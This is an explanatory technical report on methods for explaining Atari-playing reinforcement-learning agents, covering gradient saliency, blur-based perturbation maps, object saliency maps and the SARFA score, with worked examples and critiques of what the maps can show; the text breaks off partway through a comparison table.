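# Explaining Atari-playing reinforcement-learning agents with blurred frames, generated states and attention bottlenecks

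## Atari agents and what can be asked of them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Since 2013 researchers have used it to train neural networks to play games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, learning only from the screen image and the score. The agents became strong quickly. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported human-level play on 42 of 57 games. But a trained agent is a network of perhaps a million numerical weights, and nothing in it amounts to a reason for moving the paddle up or shooting one alien and not another. Explaining such an agent means working out what in the picture its choices depend on.

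### Frame, action, reward

An Atari agent plays in a loop. An emulator, a program that imitates the console, draws an image, and the agent picks a joystick action. The emulator then advances the game and returns the next image and a reward, normally the change in score. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their network no access to the emulator's internal memory, and most later work has done the same. This report therefore distinguishes the *game state*, the variables inside the game program such as positions, lives and score, from the *frame*, the image the agent receives. Different game states can produce the same frame.

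In Pong, a still image shows the ball's position but not its direction, so designers usually give the agent the last four images stacked together. A network can infer approximate velocity from this stack, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. "Frame" can therefore mean either a single image or a stack, whichever the agent receives at one time step. Before stacking, the 2013 pipeline turned each image grey, shrank it and cropped it to 84 × 84 pixels. The agent also chooses an action only on every fourth image or so and repeats it in between. At 60 images a second, a stack of four therefore spans roughly a quarter of a second of play.

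Mnih and colleagues also simplified the reward. During training, they replaced every gain in score with +1 and every loss with −1, so that one set of training parameters would suit all games. This changes nothing in Pong, where each point is worth one, but it does change the reward in other games. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) found in *Graying the black box* that their Pac-Man agent gave a lower value to frames that showed a bonus box worth 100 points. Explanations of an agent's expectations should treat them as expectations of the simplified reward.

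### One Pong frame in numbers

Suppose the ball is approaching and will pass above the agent's paddle unless the paddle moves. The agent can choose up, stay or down. The figures below are invented, but every quantity in them appears again later.

| Action | Logit | Probability | Q-value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
| Stay | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Down | 0.0 | 0.09 | −0.90 | −1.38 |

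The *logits* are the raw numbers that come out of the network's last layer, one per action. A function called the *softmax* turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

Here $s$ is the frame and $z_a$ is the logit of action $a$. The probability of "up" is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. These probabilities are the *policy*, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the policy, because it depends only on the differences between logits.

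The other columns concern future reward. Agents discount it: with a discount factor of 0.99, a point won 20 steps from now counts as 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. The *state value* is the average of the Q-values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action: 0.67 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.40 − 0.09 × 0.90, or 0.48. The *advantage* is the difference between the two,

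$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

so that "up" is 0.22 better than the agent's usual play from here and "down" is 1.38 worse.

Once the ball flies past the opponent, all three Q-values might be 0.9, which would make the state value 0.9 and every advantage zero. The ball's position then strongly affects the state value but not the choice of action, so a question about what matters on this frame must specify the output. In Seaquest, a submarine game, Wang and colleagues measured an average gap of about 0.04 between the best and second-best Q-values, while the average state value was about 15. A picture of what moves a single Q-value in that game would mostly show what moves the state value.

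### The network and how it learns

Nearly all the agents use the same basic architecture. Convolutional layers slide small filters over the frame to detect local patterns, with each later layer working on the output of the one before. Fully connected layers then combine the responses from across the screen. The network outputs either one Q-value per action or a set of logits plus a state value.

The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) is a good example. Its input is a single grey 80 × 80 image. The image passes through four convolutional layers, each of which has 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels and halves the width and height, leaving a 5 × 5 grid. An LSTM (long short-term memory) layer of 256 units then carries a vector of numbers from one time step to the next, replacing the stacked images used in other agents. The last layer has one unit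 per action for the logits and one more for the state value. The memory makes the agent harder to explain, because an action can depend on something that left the screen several steps ago, and that dependence can't be found by analysing the current frame alone.

Four training algorithms, or families of them, produce most of the agents.

- **DQN** (deep Q-network), the 2013 method, learns Q-values by pulling each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value of the next frame. If "up" earned nothing at once and the next frame's best Q-value is 0.80, the estimate of 0.70 moves towards 0.79. A trained DQN has no softmax and simply takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from an occasional random move.
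- **A3C** (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) comes from Mnih, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues (2016), in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*; it runs many copies of the game in parallel and makes an action more likely in proportion to its estimated advantage. The policy is the "actor" and the state value the "critic". **A2C** is the same method with the copies updated in step.
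- **PPO** (proximal policy optimization), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, also learns from advantages but removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio in one update. With the ratio at 20%, pushing "up" from 0.67 beyond about 0.80 would bring no further gain.
- **IMPALA**, introduced in *IMPALA* (2018), separates playing from learning: many actors play and send their experience to a central learner, which computes all the updates and corrects for the actors' slightly outdated policies.

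The choice of algorithm affects explanation mainly by determining which outputs are available. A DQN outputs Q-values, from which advantages can be computed, while the other three algorithms output a policy and a state value.

### Why Atari

Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built the software that made Atari games a standard test. It wraps the emulator so that every game has the same interface: a screen of 160 × 210 pixels in 128 colours, up to 18 joystick actions, a reward and a signal that the game has ended. They chose commercial games from the 1970s and 1980s because they wanted tasks that were varied, interesting to humans and designed by somebody other than the experimenter.

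The games are small by modern standards, but looking ahead one second by brute force would take about 10⁷⁵ simulation steps. The right action can also depend on a few pixels. Zahavy and colleagues give the example of Seaquest, where a few pixels show whether the submarine has a diver aboard, which determines whether surfacing refills the air supply or loses a life. A function that maps pixels to the right action is hard to write by hand, though calling deep networks indispensable would overstate the case. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) cites hand-designed features with which a simple linear method came close to DQN on several games.

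Atari games are useful for studying explanations because people can check the answers. Anyone who has watched Breakout for a minute knows that the ball, the paddle and the bricks matter and the border doesn't. If a method identifies the border as important to an agent, that points to either a fault in the method or a strange habit in the agent. Researchers also have more control than in most settings. The console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and the environment can save a game and restore it exactly, so researchers can replay the same moment repeatedly, changing one thing each time.

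The original Atari environment was fully deterministic, so the same actions from the same start always gave the same game. Machado and colleagues warned that an agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. Almost nothing on the screen may matter to such an agent, so a map showing this may be correct even if it looks broken. To discourage memorisation, they proposed "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the agent's new one. It helps to know whether an agent trained with sticky actions before interpreting an explanation of its behaviour.

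### Two early tools

Before 2018 researchers who wanted to look inside an Atari agent mostly used t-SNE plots or gradient saliency.

t-SNE is a technique for drawing high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions so that points which were close neighbours tend to stay close. Zahavy and colleagues let a trained DQN play, recorded the 512 activations of its last hidden layer at each of 120,000 moments, and plotted every moment as a point. They found real structure. In Breakout, the moments at which the agent was digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall formed clusters of their own, and once play entered those clusters it stayed there until the tunnel was finished. In Seaquest the points divided by oxygen level and by the number of divers collected. One odd Breakout cluster turned out to come from an emulator bug that let the ball through a half-dug tunnel.

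Such a plot is hard to interpret because it has no labels. Zahavy and colleagues had to write detectors for each game (ball position, missing bricks, oxygen), colour the points by each in turn, and click through the underlying images. They named this manual labour as the method's drawback. A more serious one may be that closeness on the plot only means that the hidden activations were similar. A reader can't tell from the plot which part of the frame made them similar, or whether the agent would have acted differently with more oxygen. Comparing agents is also awkward because, as *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes, the standard plot is based on one agent's internal representation.

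Gradient saliency deals with individual frames. It takes an output, such as the state value, and computes its derivative with respect to every input pixel. Together these derivatives form the Jacobian, and the saliency map shows their absolute values, $|\nabla_s V(s)|$. Wang and colleagues made one map for the state value and another for the advantage of the best action in the racing game Enduro. The value map lit up along the road, especially at the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage map stayed nearly blank on an open road and lit up when a car was directly ahead. This is what we would expect from the definitions, since steering hardly matters when there is nothing to hit, but the examples are only two chosen moments from one game.

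The maps were much less helpful over whole episodes, and Greydanus and colleagues said they developed another method because the maps were generally poor. The problem is that a derivative measures the effect of making one pixel very slightly brighter, and no event in Pong changes the screen that way. Changing all the pixels in the direction of their derivatives produces an image that the game could never draw. A derivative can also be close to zero for an object whose removal would greatly change the network's output, if the network's response to that object has already levelled off.

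Even a clear saliency map can be over-interpreted. Zahavy and colleagues show a Seaquest frame in which a diver is salient and the agent shoots at it, and they conclude that the network mistook the diver for an enemy. The map shows only that the diver's pixels affect the value estimate; they inferred the mistake from the shooting. They also found that the score digits were salient in several games, and suspected that relying on them kept their Breakout agent from coping with the second screen of bricks. A map can't show whether this is true, but training an agent that never receives those pixels might, as they suggested.

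### Three questions

In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Saulières counted more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents and found no agreed way to classify them. For agents that play from pixels, starting with what the investigator wants to know is more useful than starting with a classification.

One can ask which parts of a particular frame affect an agent's outputs. Gradient saliency was an attempt to answer this. The alternative is to alter the frame visibly, for instance by blurring one small region at a time, and measure how the outputs change. One can also ask what a frame would have to look like for the agent to rate it as excellent, hopeless or decisive. Optimising the pixels directly does not work well here. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) reports that the usual techniques produced images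 far from any valid game state, so the later methods search through the output of a network trained to draw plausible frames. Finally, one can ask what information reaches the decision at all. This is hard to answer for an ordinary agent because everything on the screen enters the network, so some researchers build a different agent that has to read the frame through a narrow attention stage.

| Question | Family of methods | Access needed | Cost | Form of the result |
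|---|---|---|---|---|
| What on this frame moves the outputs? | Perturbing parts of the frame | Outputs only, but including logits or values | Up to a few hundred runs of the network per frame | A heatmap over the frame |
| Which frames would push a chosen output to an extreme, or change the action? | Generating frames | Gradients through the agent, and a stock of its frames | Training a generator, then a search for each picture | Synthetic frames |
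| What information reaches the decision at all? | Building in a bottleneck | Retraining with a new architecture | A full training run, often tens of millions of frames | An attention map at every step |

In practice, the choice of method often depends on the requirements in the access column. Someone who can run a trained agent and read its logits can start perturbing frames immediately, but someone who can observe only which button the agent presses will miss every change too small to alter that choice. In the Pong example, blurring the ball might cut the probability of "up" from 0.67 to 0.45, but an agent that always takes its most likely action would still press up.

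Adding an attention bottleneck means retraining, which produces a new agent. The attention maps describe how this new agent plays, but the original may have reached the same score by relying on something else. The new agent is also only partly transparent. Its attention stage limits what information gets in, but an ordinary opaque network still turns that information into an action.

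## Blurring parts of the frame to see what the agent relies on

Greydanus and colleagues made saliency maps without using gradients. They blurred one small region of the frame at a time and scored each region by how much the agent's outputs changed.

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. If a network has learned to recognise robins, removing the robin from a photograph should change its output, but removing a patch of sky should not. It is hard to remove something without adding something else. Covering part of the image with a grey square adds a new colour and four edges, which the network may respond to. Blurring adds less because it mostly spreads out what was already there.

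### The procedure

Greydanus and colleagues applied the method to their A3C agents with LSTM memory. To score the location $(i,j)$ on the current frame $I_t$:

1. Blur a copy of the whole frame with a Gaussian filter that has a standard deviation of 3 pixels. Call the result $A(I_t)$.
2. Build a mask $M(i,j)$ the size of the frame, containing a Gaussian bump centred on $(i,j)$ with a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
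3. Mix the two images, taking the blurred one where the mask is high and the original where it is low.
4. Run the network on the original frame and on the mixed one, and note the logits and the state value each time.
5. Take half the squared change in the logits as the policy saliency, and half the squared change in the state value as the value saliency.
6. Move the centre by 5 pixels and repeat from step 2 until the grid covers the frame.
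7. Enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the game screen and lay it over the picture, with policy saliency in blue and value saliency in red.

In symbols, the mixed frame is

$$I'_t = I_t \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I_t) \odot M(i,j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching pixels, and the two scores are

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z(I_t) - z(I'_t)\rVert^2, \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(V(I_t) - V(I'_t)\bigr)^2,$$

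where $z$ is the list of logits and $V$ the state value.

Suppose an agent has three actions with logits (2.0, 0.5, 0.1), and blurring a region changes them to (1.2, 0.9, 0.1). The changes are −0.8, +0.4 and 0, so the policy saliency is half the sum of their squares, (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.40. If the state value falls from 3.0 to 2.6 under the same blur, the value saliency is half the squared change, 0.16/2 = 0.08. The blur also cuts the probability of the first action from 0.73 to 0.48.

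Squaring removes the direction of the change, so a blur that produced logits of (2.8, 0.1, 0.1) would also score 0.40, although it raises the first action's probability to 0.88. Saving the individual logit changes is useful because it shows which action gained, and it needs no extra computation. The score can also be positive when the policy stays the same. Adding 0.5 to all three logits, for example, gives a score of 0.375. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. This is probably because probabilities barely change when the agent is nearly certain. For example, logits of (8, 0, 0) and (6, 0, 0) both give the first action a probability above 99%.

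### Settings, memory and cost

The mask has to peak at about 1, because a Gaussian scaled to sum to one would peak at 0.006 here and leave the frame almost unchanged. With the right scaling, the blurred image replaces almost all of the original at the centre, and makes up 61% of the mix 5 pixels away and 14% at 10 pixels. A ball two pixels in size then drops to under 4% of its original brightness. For an object this small, the blur comes closer to deleting the ball than to making the agent less certain where it is, which is how Greydanus and colleagues describe the effect. Blurring the interior of a large area of even colour, however, changes nothing, so the interior scores about zero however much the agent relies on it.

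The 3 in step 1 is easy to get wrong. Greydanus and colleagues called it a variance in their 2017 workshop version, but a blur with that variance would leave the two-pixel ball at about 10% of its brightness. Their later paper writes it as a sigma. So does xaitk-saliency's *Saliency Generation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a notebook that re-runs the method on their Breakout agent using a Python package for making saliency maps.

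The mask is wide compared with a ball or a paddle, so one object raises the saliency at several neighbouring grid points, and some of that saliency falls on whatever is next to the object. To measure how much is misplaced, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built their own version of Pong, labelled the pixels of every object and added up the saliency on each. More than 60% of the blur method's saliency fell on the background, and the two gradient methods they tried did no better. They also suspected that when the paddle was near the top wall, its saliency was spilling onto the game score displayed there.

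The procedure blurs only the current frame and leaves the LSTM's memory unchanged. In code, this means recording the memory during play and loading the same copy before every blurred pass. The memory has to come from the same point in play as the frame. In the xaitk-saliency notebook, the saved image is the one that arrives after the agent's action, but the saved memory is one step too old and doesn't include the previous frame. Anyone adapting the code can detect this mismatch by running the unblurred frame with the stored memory and checking whether the logits match those recorded in play. For agents that take a stack of four images, blurring the ball in only the newest image leaves it clear in the other three, so the investigator has to decide whether to blur one image or all four and report that choice.

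Sampling an 80 × 80 frame every 5 pixels gives a 16 × 16 grid, so each frame needs 256 passes on blurred images and one on the original. Every pass yields both logits and a state value, so the same passes produce both saliency maps. Scoring every pixel would take 6,400 passes and add little, since neighbouring masks overlap so much. Greydanus and colleagues watched three episodes of 2,000 frames each, which would take about 1.5 million passes on the coarser grid. That is manageable for a network this small, and a graphics card can run the passes in batches because they are independent. Greydanus (2017) published the code, the trained agents and the saliency videos in *visualize atari*.

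### Why a blur might work better than a gradient

Greydanus and colleagues argued that their score is a kind of gradient. For a small change to the frame, the change in the logits is roughly the length of the step times the slope in that direction. Writing $v$ for the direction from the original frame to the blurred one,

$$S_\pi \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert I'_t - I_t\rVert^2\,\lVert \nabla_v z\rVert^2 .$$

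An ordinary gradient can point in any direction in a space of 6,400 pixel values, but the blur allows only one direction at each location, towards less detail in that patch of the picture. They hypothesised that this restriction makes the maps easier to read.

The argument is reasonable but needs two qualifications. The paper describes the score as proportional to the squared slope, but the factor relating them varies across the frame. Blurring changes a bright object on black much more than a faint one, so the map reflects both the network's sensitivity and the image's contrast. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and blurring away a ball is a large one. This probably helps the method, since a large change can reveal objects that a gradient misses because the network's response has levelled off.

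The evidence that blur maps are clearer than gradient maps is mostly visual. Greydanus and colleagues drew both maps side by side for a Breakout frame in their notebook, and the blur map is easier to relate to the objects in the game. But they set the brightness of each map by hand, multiplying the gradient scores by 1 and 15 and the blur scores by 200 and 100.

### Policy maps and value maps

That notebook uses the 200 for policy saliency and the 100 for value saliency, so a patch that looks more blue than red doesn't necessarily matter more to the policy than to the value. The raw numbers, such as the 0.40 and 0.08 in the example above, aren't comparable either, because logits have no natural unit and state value is in units of discounted reward. Comparing locations within one map is safer than comparing the two maps, or maps from games with different numbers of actions.

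The two maps can be compared by where they are bright, and they often differ. In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues found that the trained agent's policy map was bright on the ball and the paddle, while the value map was bright in the upper left corner, where the agent was tunnelling through the bricks. This is plausible, since the next move depends on where the ball will land and the expected score depends on how soon the ball will get behind the wall. The xaitk-saliency notebook re-ran the agent for a game of 2,179 steps and also found that holes in the wall strongly affected the value. The map isn't enough to support the notebook's further suggestion that the agent has learned to create the holes, because an agent that made them by accident could still have learned that more points follow.

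For a DQN, which outputs Q-values instead of logits, the results also depend on which output is analysed. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compared five perturbation methods and found that analysing an agent's action values gave considerably different results from analysing its state value.

### Readings of three strong agents

Greydanus and colleagues trained agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout on 40 million frames each, by which point the agents scored well above humans. They then watched saliency videos and noted what stood out. When they say an agent "attends to" something, they mean only that the saliency there was high, since these agents have no attention mechanism. In a separate experiment, they had added hint pixels to the frame, so they knew what the saliency maps should highlight, and the maps did highlight those pixels.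 They had no such check for the strategies described below.

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. While the agent was positioning its paddle for this shot, the paddle was salient and almost nothing else was, not even the ball. Once the shot was on its way, saliency centred entirely on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the ball and the opponent move deterministically, and that it had overfitted to this one opponent. Before seeing the maps, they had supposed from watching it play that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

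The agent may be ignoring the ball and running through memorised moves, but an agent that tracks the ball closely could produce the same blank patch. Blurring the current frame leaves intact the LSTM's memory of the ball in earlier frames, from which the agent may be able to extrapolate the ball's path by one frame. Blurring the ball for ten frames in a row would help to tell the two explanations apart, since an agent running through memorised moves should still make the shot, while one that tracks the ball should start to miss. In the workshop version, Greydanus and colleagues wrote that the agent ignored the ball "probably because" its movement was deterministic. The 2018 paper drops the "probably" without reporting a test.

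In Space Invaders, the researchers couldn't tell from ordinary video whether the agent was targeting individual aliens or spraying shots at dense clusters. With the saliency maps, they saw one alien become salient to the policy before the agent shot at it, and then to the value, as if in anticipation of the points. They interpreted this as aiming. The timing fits, but an alien the agent was trying to avoid would also affect the policy. At the same moment, the value map was bright on an alien the agent had just destroyed, so not every bright alien was a target. Both maps also tended to be bright above the ship, which the researchers thought might show whether it had cover or a clear shot.

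In Breakout, Greydanus et al. (2018) expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the saliency map for the agent's value estimate was fairly inactive at first. Twenty frames later it was bright on the far left of the wall, and it stayed bright there for the next 70 frames. They described the agent as entering and leaving a "tunneling mode" within a single frame. The sudden change could also come from the blurring method, because blur has little effect inside an intact, evenly coloured stretch of wall and much more once there is a hole, and a brick disappears in a single frame. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) later gave evidence against the broader claim that the agent aims at tunnels. When the bricks were moved sideways, the saliency did not simply move with the tunnel.

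### How the maps change during training

To see how such strategies develop, Greydanus and colleagues saved a copy of each agent every ten million frames and made maps for all the copies using the same images. In Breakout the early maps were diffuse. With training, the policy map became concentrated on the ball and paddle, and the value map on the tunnel. In Space Invaders the half-trained agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps highlighted the shield in front of the agent's ship. Later copies appeared to aim, even at the high-value ship that crosses the top of the screen. The Pong maps shifted slightly towards the ball, which does not quite fit the account of the kill shot.

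All the pictures came from games played by fully trained agents. An untrained Breakout agent almost never reaches a half-dug tunnel, so its map may be diffuse partly because the scene is unfamiliar. To address this, Beylier and colleagues drew a fixed set of 50 inputs from both trained and untrained agents, then tracked the share of saliency on each object throughout training, for ten agents per algorithm. They mainly used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, but they repeated the central measurements with the blur and two gradient methods.

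In Breakout, the share of saliency on the bricks and the score fell early, while the share on the ball and the paddle rose, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. All four methods showed a similar overall pattern, which supports this early shift better than a few chosen pictures would. Later changes depended on the algorithm. In DQN agents, the share on the bricks rose again and ended at about 60%, compared with about 20% in A2C and PPO agents. The sequence that Greydanus and colleagues saw in A3C agents therefore should not be generalized to all Breakout agents.

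Saulières reports that Guo and colleagues (2021) also used the blur method, comparing agents' maps with recordings of where human players looked. The agents' maps became more like the human ones during training. This is reassuring, though an agent could respond to the same objects as a person and use them differently.

### Diagnosing weak agents

The same training never produced an agent that beat human scores in Ms. Pacman, Frostbite or Enduro, and Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to look for the reasons.

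Several of the partly trained Ms. Pacman agents seemed to track Pac-Man's position by following the corridors, which change appearance as he eats the dots. Pac-Man himself and the ghosts had little saliency. This prompted the researchers to look at the reward, and they found that being caught by a ghost scored zero, with no penalty. This is the most useful of the three diagnoses because it led to a fact about the game that anyone can check without a saliency map. The missing penalty doesn't fully explain the failure, since a caught agent also loses the points it would have gone on to collect, but that loss is a weaker and more delayed signal than a penalty.

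In Frostbite, where the player jumps between floating platforms, the map was bright on the goal at the top of the screen and not on the platform the agent needed to land on next. In Enduro, it was bright on the distant mountains and not on a nearby car. Greydanus and colleagues presumed the agent was steering by the mountains. In both games they treated the bright object as a distraction that kept the agent from playing well, but the agent's reliance on it could equally be a symptom of not having learned to play well. An agent that hasn't learned to avoid cars will have a policy that depends on something else, and removing the mountains wouldn't necessarily teach it about cars. Retraining with the mountains hidden would show which explanation is right.

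### Perturbing the memory

Blurring the frame does not alter the agent's memory, so Greydanus and colleagues ran a small additional test on it. The LSTM stores its long-term memory in a list of numbers called the cell state. These numbers don't correspond to positions on the screen, so they can't be blurred. The researchers instead scaled every number down by 1%, which slightly reduces the weight of memory relative to what the network extracts from the current frame, and measured how much the policy changed.

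In Pong and Breakout, shrinking the numbers in the agent's memory had the greatest effect just before the ball reached the paddle. In Space Invaders, the researchers saw no clear pattern. The Pong and Breakout results may mean that the agent uses its memory of the ball's path at the moment of contact, but the researchers called the result preliminary and noted that the policy may be most sensitive to *any* perturbation at that moment. A fair comparison would measure how much perturbing the frame changes the policy at each step, then look for steps where perturbing the memory has a relatively larger effect. Even that would not show what the memory contained, because all 256 numbers are shrunk together.

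### What sensitivity leaves open

A high score means that blurring a region changed an output, but it doesn't show how the agent uses what is there. An agent that shoots at an alien and one that dodges it both depend on the alien's position, so both will produce a bright patch. The saved logit changes narrow this down a little. If blurring the alien lowers the logit for "fire", that fits aiming better than dodging. But a person still has to explain how the agent's behavior connects from one frame to the next, and usually more than one explanation fits.

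Blurring also changes the pixels without changing the game state, as Atrey and colleagues point out, so the network receives an image that the game could not have drawn, and its response may mean little. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* found that even maps made with blurs show only how sensitive the agent is to that type of perturbation. A less demanding use of the maps is to cross-check another method. In *Neural architecture impact on identifying temporally extended Reinforcement Learning tasks*, George (2023) built agents that produce their own attention maps, then computed blur maps to see whether both highlighted the same parts of the screen.

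Low scores need as much care, because the agent may still rely on a region that scores low. If two regions carry the same information, blurring one may change nothing because the other remains. Blurring also only degrades what is already on the screen, so it can't test whether the absence of an object matters. An Enduro agent may hold its course because the lane ahead is empty, but blurring empty road leaves it unchanged, and the score is zero. Testing whether the emptiness matters requires drawing a car there. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that saliency methods in general need a supplied frame. The blur map therefore can't reveal a dangerous situation that is missing from the recordings.

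## Choosing the perturbation and the score, and checking the map

Making a perturbation map means choosing what to replace a region with and how to turn the change in the agent's outputs into one number. Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur and half the squared change in all the logits. Other researchers have changed both, partly because the original score can highlight things that have little to do with the action the agent took. Different choices can give quite different maps of the same frame, so it helps to have checks that don't depend on whether a map looks sensible.

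### What to put in place of a region

Ideally, a fill would remove the information in a region, add none, and leave a frame like those the agent saw in training. No fill does all three everywhere, because the agent still sees an image in the filled region. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that an agent cannot be expected to treat a placeholder value as "unknown" unless it was trained to.

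| Fill | What it can add | Where the result still resembles a game frame |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | A smudge that may look like another object | Small objects on an even background |
| Black | Edges, or a black object on a coloured background | Games with a black background, such as Space Invaders |
| Grey | A grey block with edges | Almost nowhere |
| Random noise | Specks and edges all over the region | Nowhere |
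| Average of many frames | Faint traces of objects that are often there | Scenes with a background that stays still |
| Background colour over one whole object | Little, if the outline is right | Wherever the game could draw the scene without that object |

Blur can mislead an agent, even though it looks like the mildest of these perturbations. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to move simulated robot arms towards a target visible in a 64 × 64 camera image. Some of the agents sometimes confused the blurred spot with the target, which can make a map bright over an empty patch of table. Dai and colleagues saw this as a failing of the saliency method and not necessarily of the agent. They replaced the blur with a circle, 5 pixels in radius, copied from an average frame of the agents' test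 runs. The new maps had fewer artefacts.

An average frame works well when the camera is fixed, because it looks much like the empty scene. In Atari, how well it works depends on the game. In Pong, the ball moves so much that it nearly vanishes from the average, but the opponent's paddle leaves a faint column. In a scrolling game such as River Raid, the average blends different river banks into an image that the agent never sees.

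Changes in individual logits can reveal when an agent mistakes the perturbed patch for a game object. Suppose a Pong agent's logit for "up" rises whenever the patch is above its paddle, and its logit for "down" rises whenever the patch is below. The agent is then probably responding to the patch as if it were the ball, so the saliency there doesn't show what the agent relies on in the original frame.

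### Removing whole objects

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, removed one object at a time instead of working through a grid. Their *object saliency maps* require a small template picture of each kind of object. The procedure is:

1. Slide each template across the frame and record every place where it matches closely.
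2. Paint over one of these objects with the background colour, giving a new frame $s_o$.
3. Run the network on the original frame and on $s_o$, and subtract the Q-values of the action $a$ that the agent chose:

$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a).$$

4. Shade the object according to $w$, and repeat for the next object.

The sign of the score shows whether an object raises or lowers the Q-value of the agent's action. Suppose an agent in Ms. Pacman goes right with a Q-value of 5.0. If removing a pellet lowers the Q-value to 4.8, the pellet scores +0.2 and counts as a "good" object. If removing a ghost raises it to 5.6, the ghost scores −0.6 and counts as "bad". The blur method's scores are squared, so they would not show whether an object is good or bad.

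The method also takes little compute. Iyer and colleagues count two passes through the network per object, but the pass on the original frame is the same each time, so ten objects need only 11 passes, compared with 257 for the blur grid.

This method depends on finding the objects. In a companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) made the templates by hand, tried three similarity measures, and checked the matching on 100 labelled images from each of five games. An object that the matcher misses gets no score, and neither does anything without a template. This is a serious limitation when looking for an agent's strange habits. For example, Greydanus and colleagues found that their Enduro agent's map was bright on the distant mountains, and few people would think to make a template for those.

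Removing an object doesn't always leave a valid frame either. In Ms. Pacman, mazes with one pellet fewer appear often, but a maze in play never appears without Pac-Man. Some agents in these two papers also receive extra input channels that mark where each kind of object is. For those agents, painting over an object in the picture isn't enough, because its channel would still mark it.

### Which change in the outputs to count

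The squared change in the logits includes every action, whether or not the agent took it. It also includes any constant added to all the logits, even though this doesn't affect the policy. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) uses the same kind of blur but computes the score from probabilities, so the constant drops out. Dai and colleagues considered the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies before and after the perturbation, which the constant doesn't affect either. Their maps looked much the same as with logits, so the problem may not be large for every agent.

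For a DQN, adding a constant to every Q-value changes how much reward the agent expects whatever it does. Iyer and colleagues scored the change in the chosen action's Q-value, which therefore mixes the question of how good the situation is with the question of why the agent prefers this action to the others.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score to separate them. In one example, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it changes the value of every move, so both older scores highlight it. Removing one black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive without affecting the move Stockfish chose, and the squared score highlights this pawn too. Puri and colleagues wanted both pieces to score low.

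Their method is SARFA, short for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action, $s$ the original frame and $s'$ the perturbed one. SARFA first puts the Q-values through a softmax and measures how much the chosen action's share falls:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a).$$

This is the *specificity* part. A change that affects all actions equally gives $\Delta p = 0$. For the *relevance* part, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest, giving a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$. It then measures how far the perturbation moves that distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

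$$D_{KL}=\sum_{a\neq\hat a}P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)},\qquad K=\frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}.$$

$K$ is 1 when the other actions keep their relative standing, and approaches 0 as the divergence grows. The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

$$S=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}.$$

### The scores on one example

Suppose an agent with Q-values of (2, 1, 0) chooses the first action. Using those values as logits gives that action a softmax probability of 0.67.

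| Effect of the perturbation | New values | Half squared change in all logits | Fall in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three fall by 1 | (1, 0, −1) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
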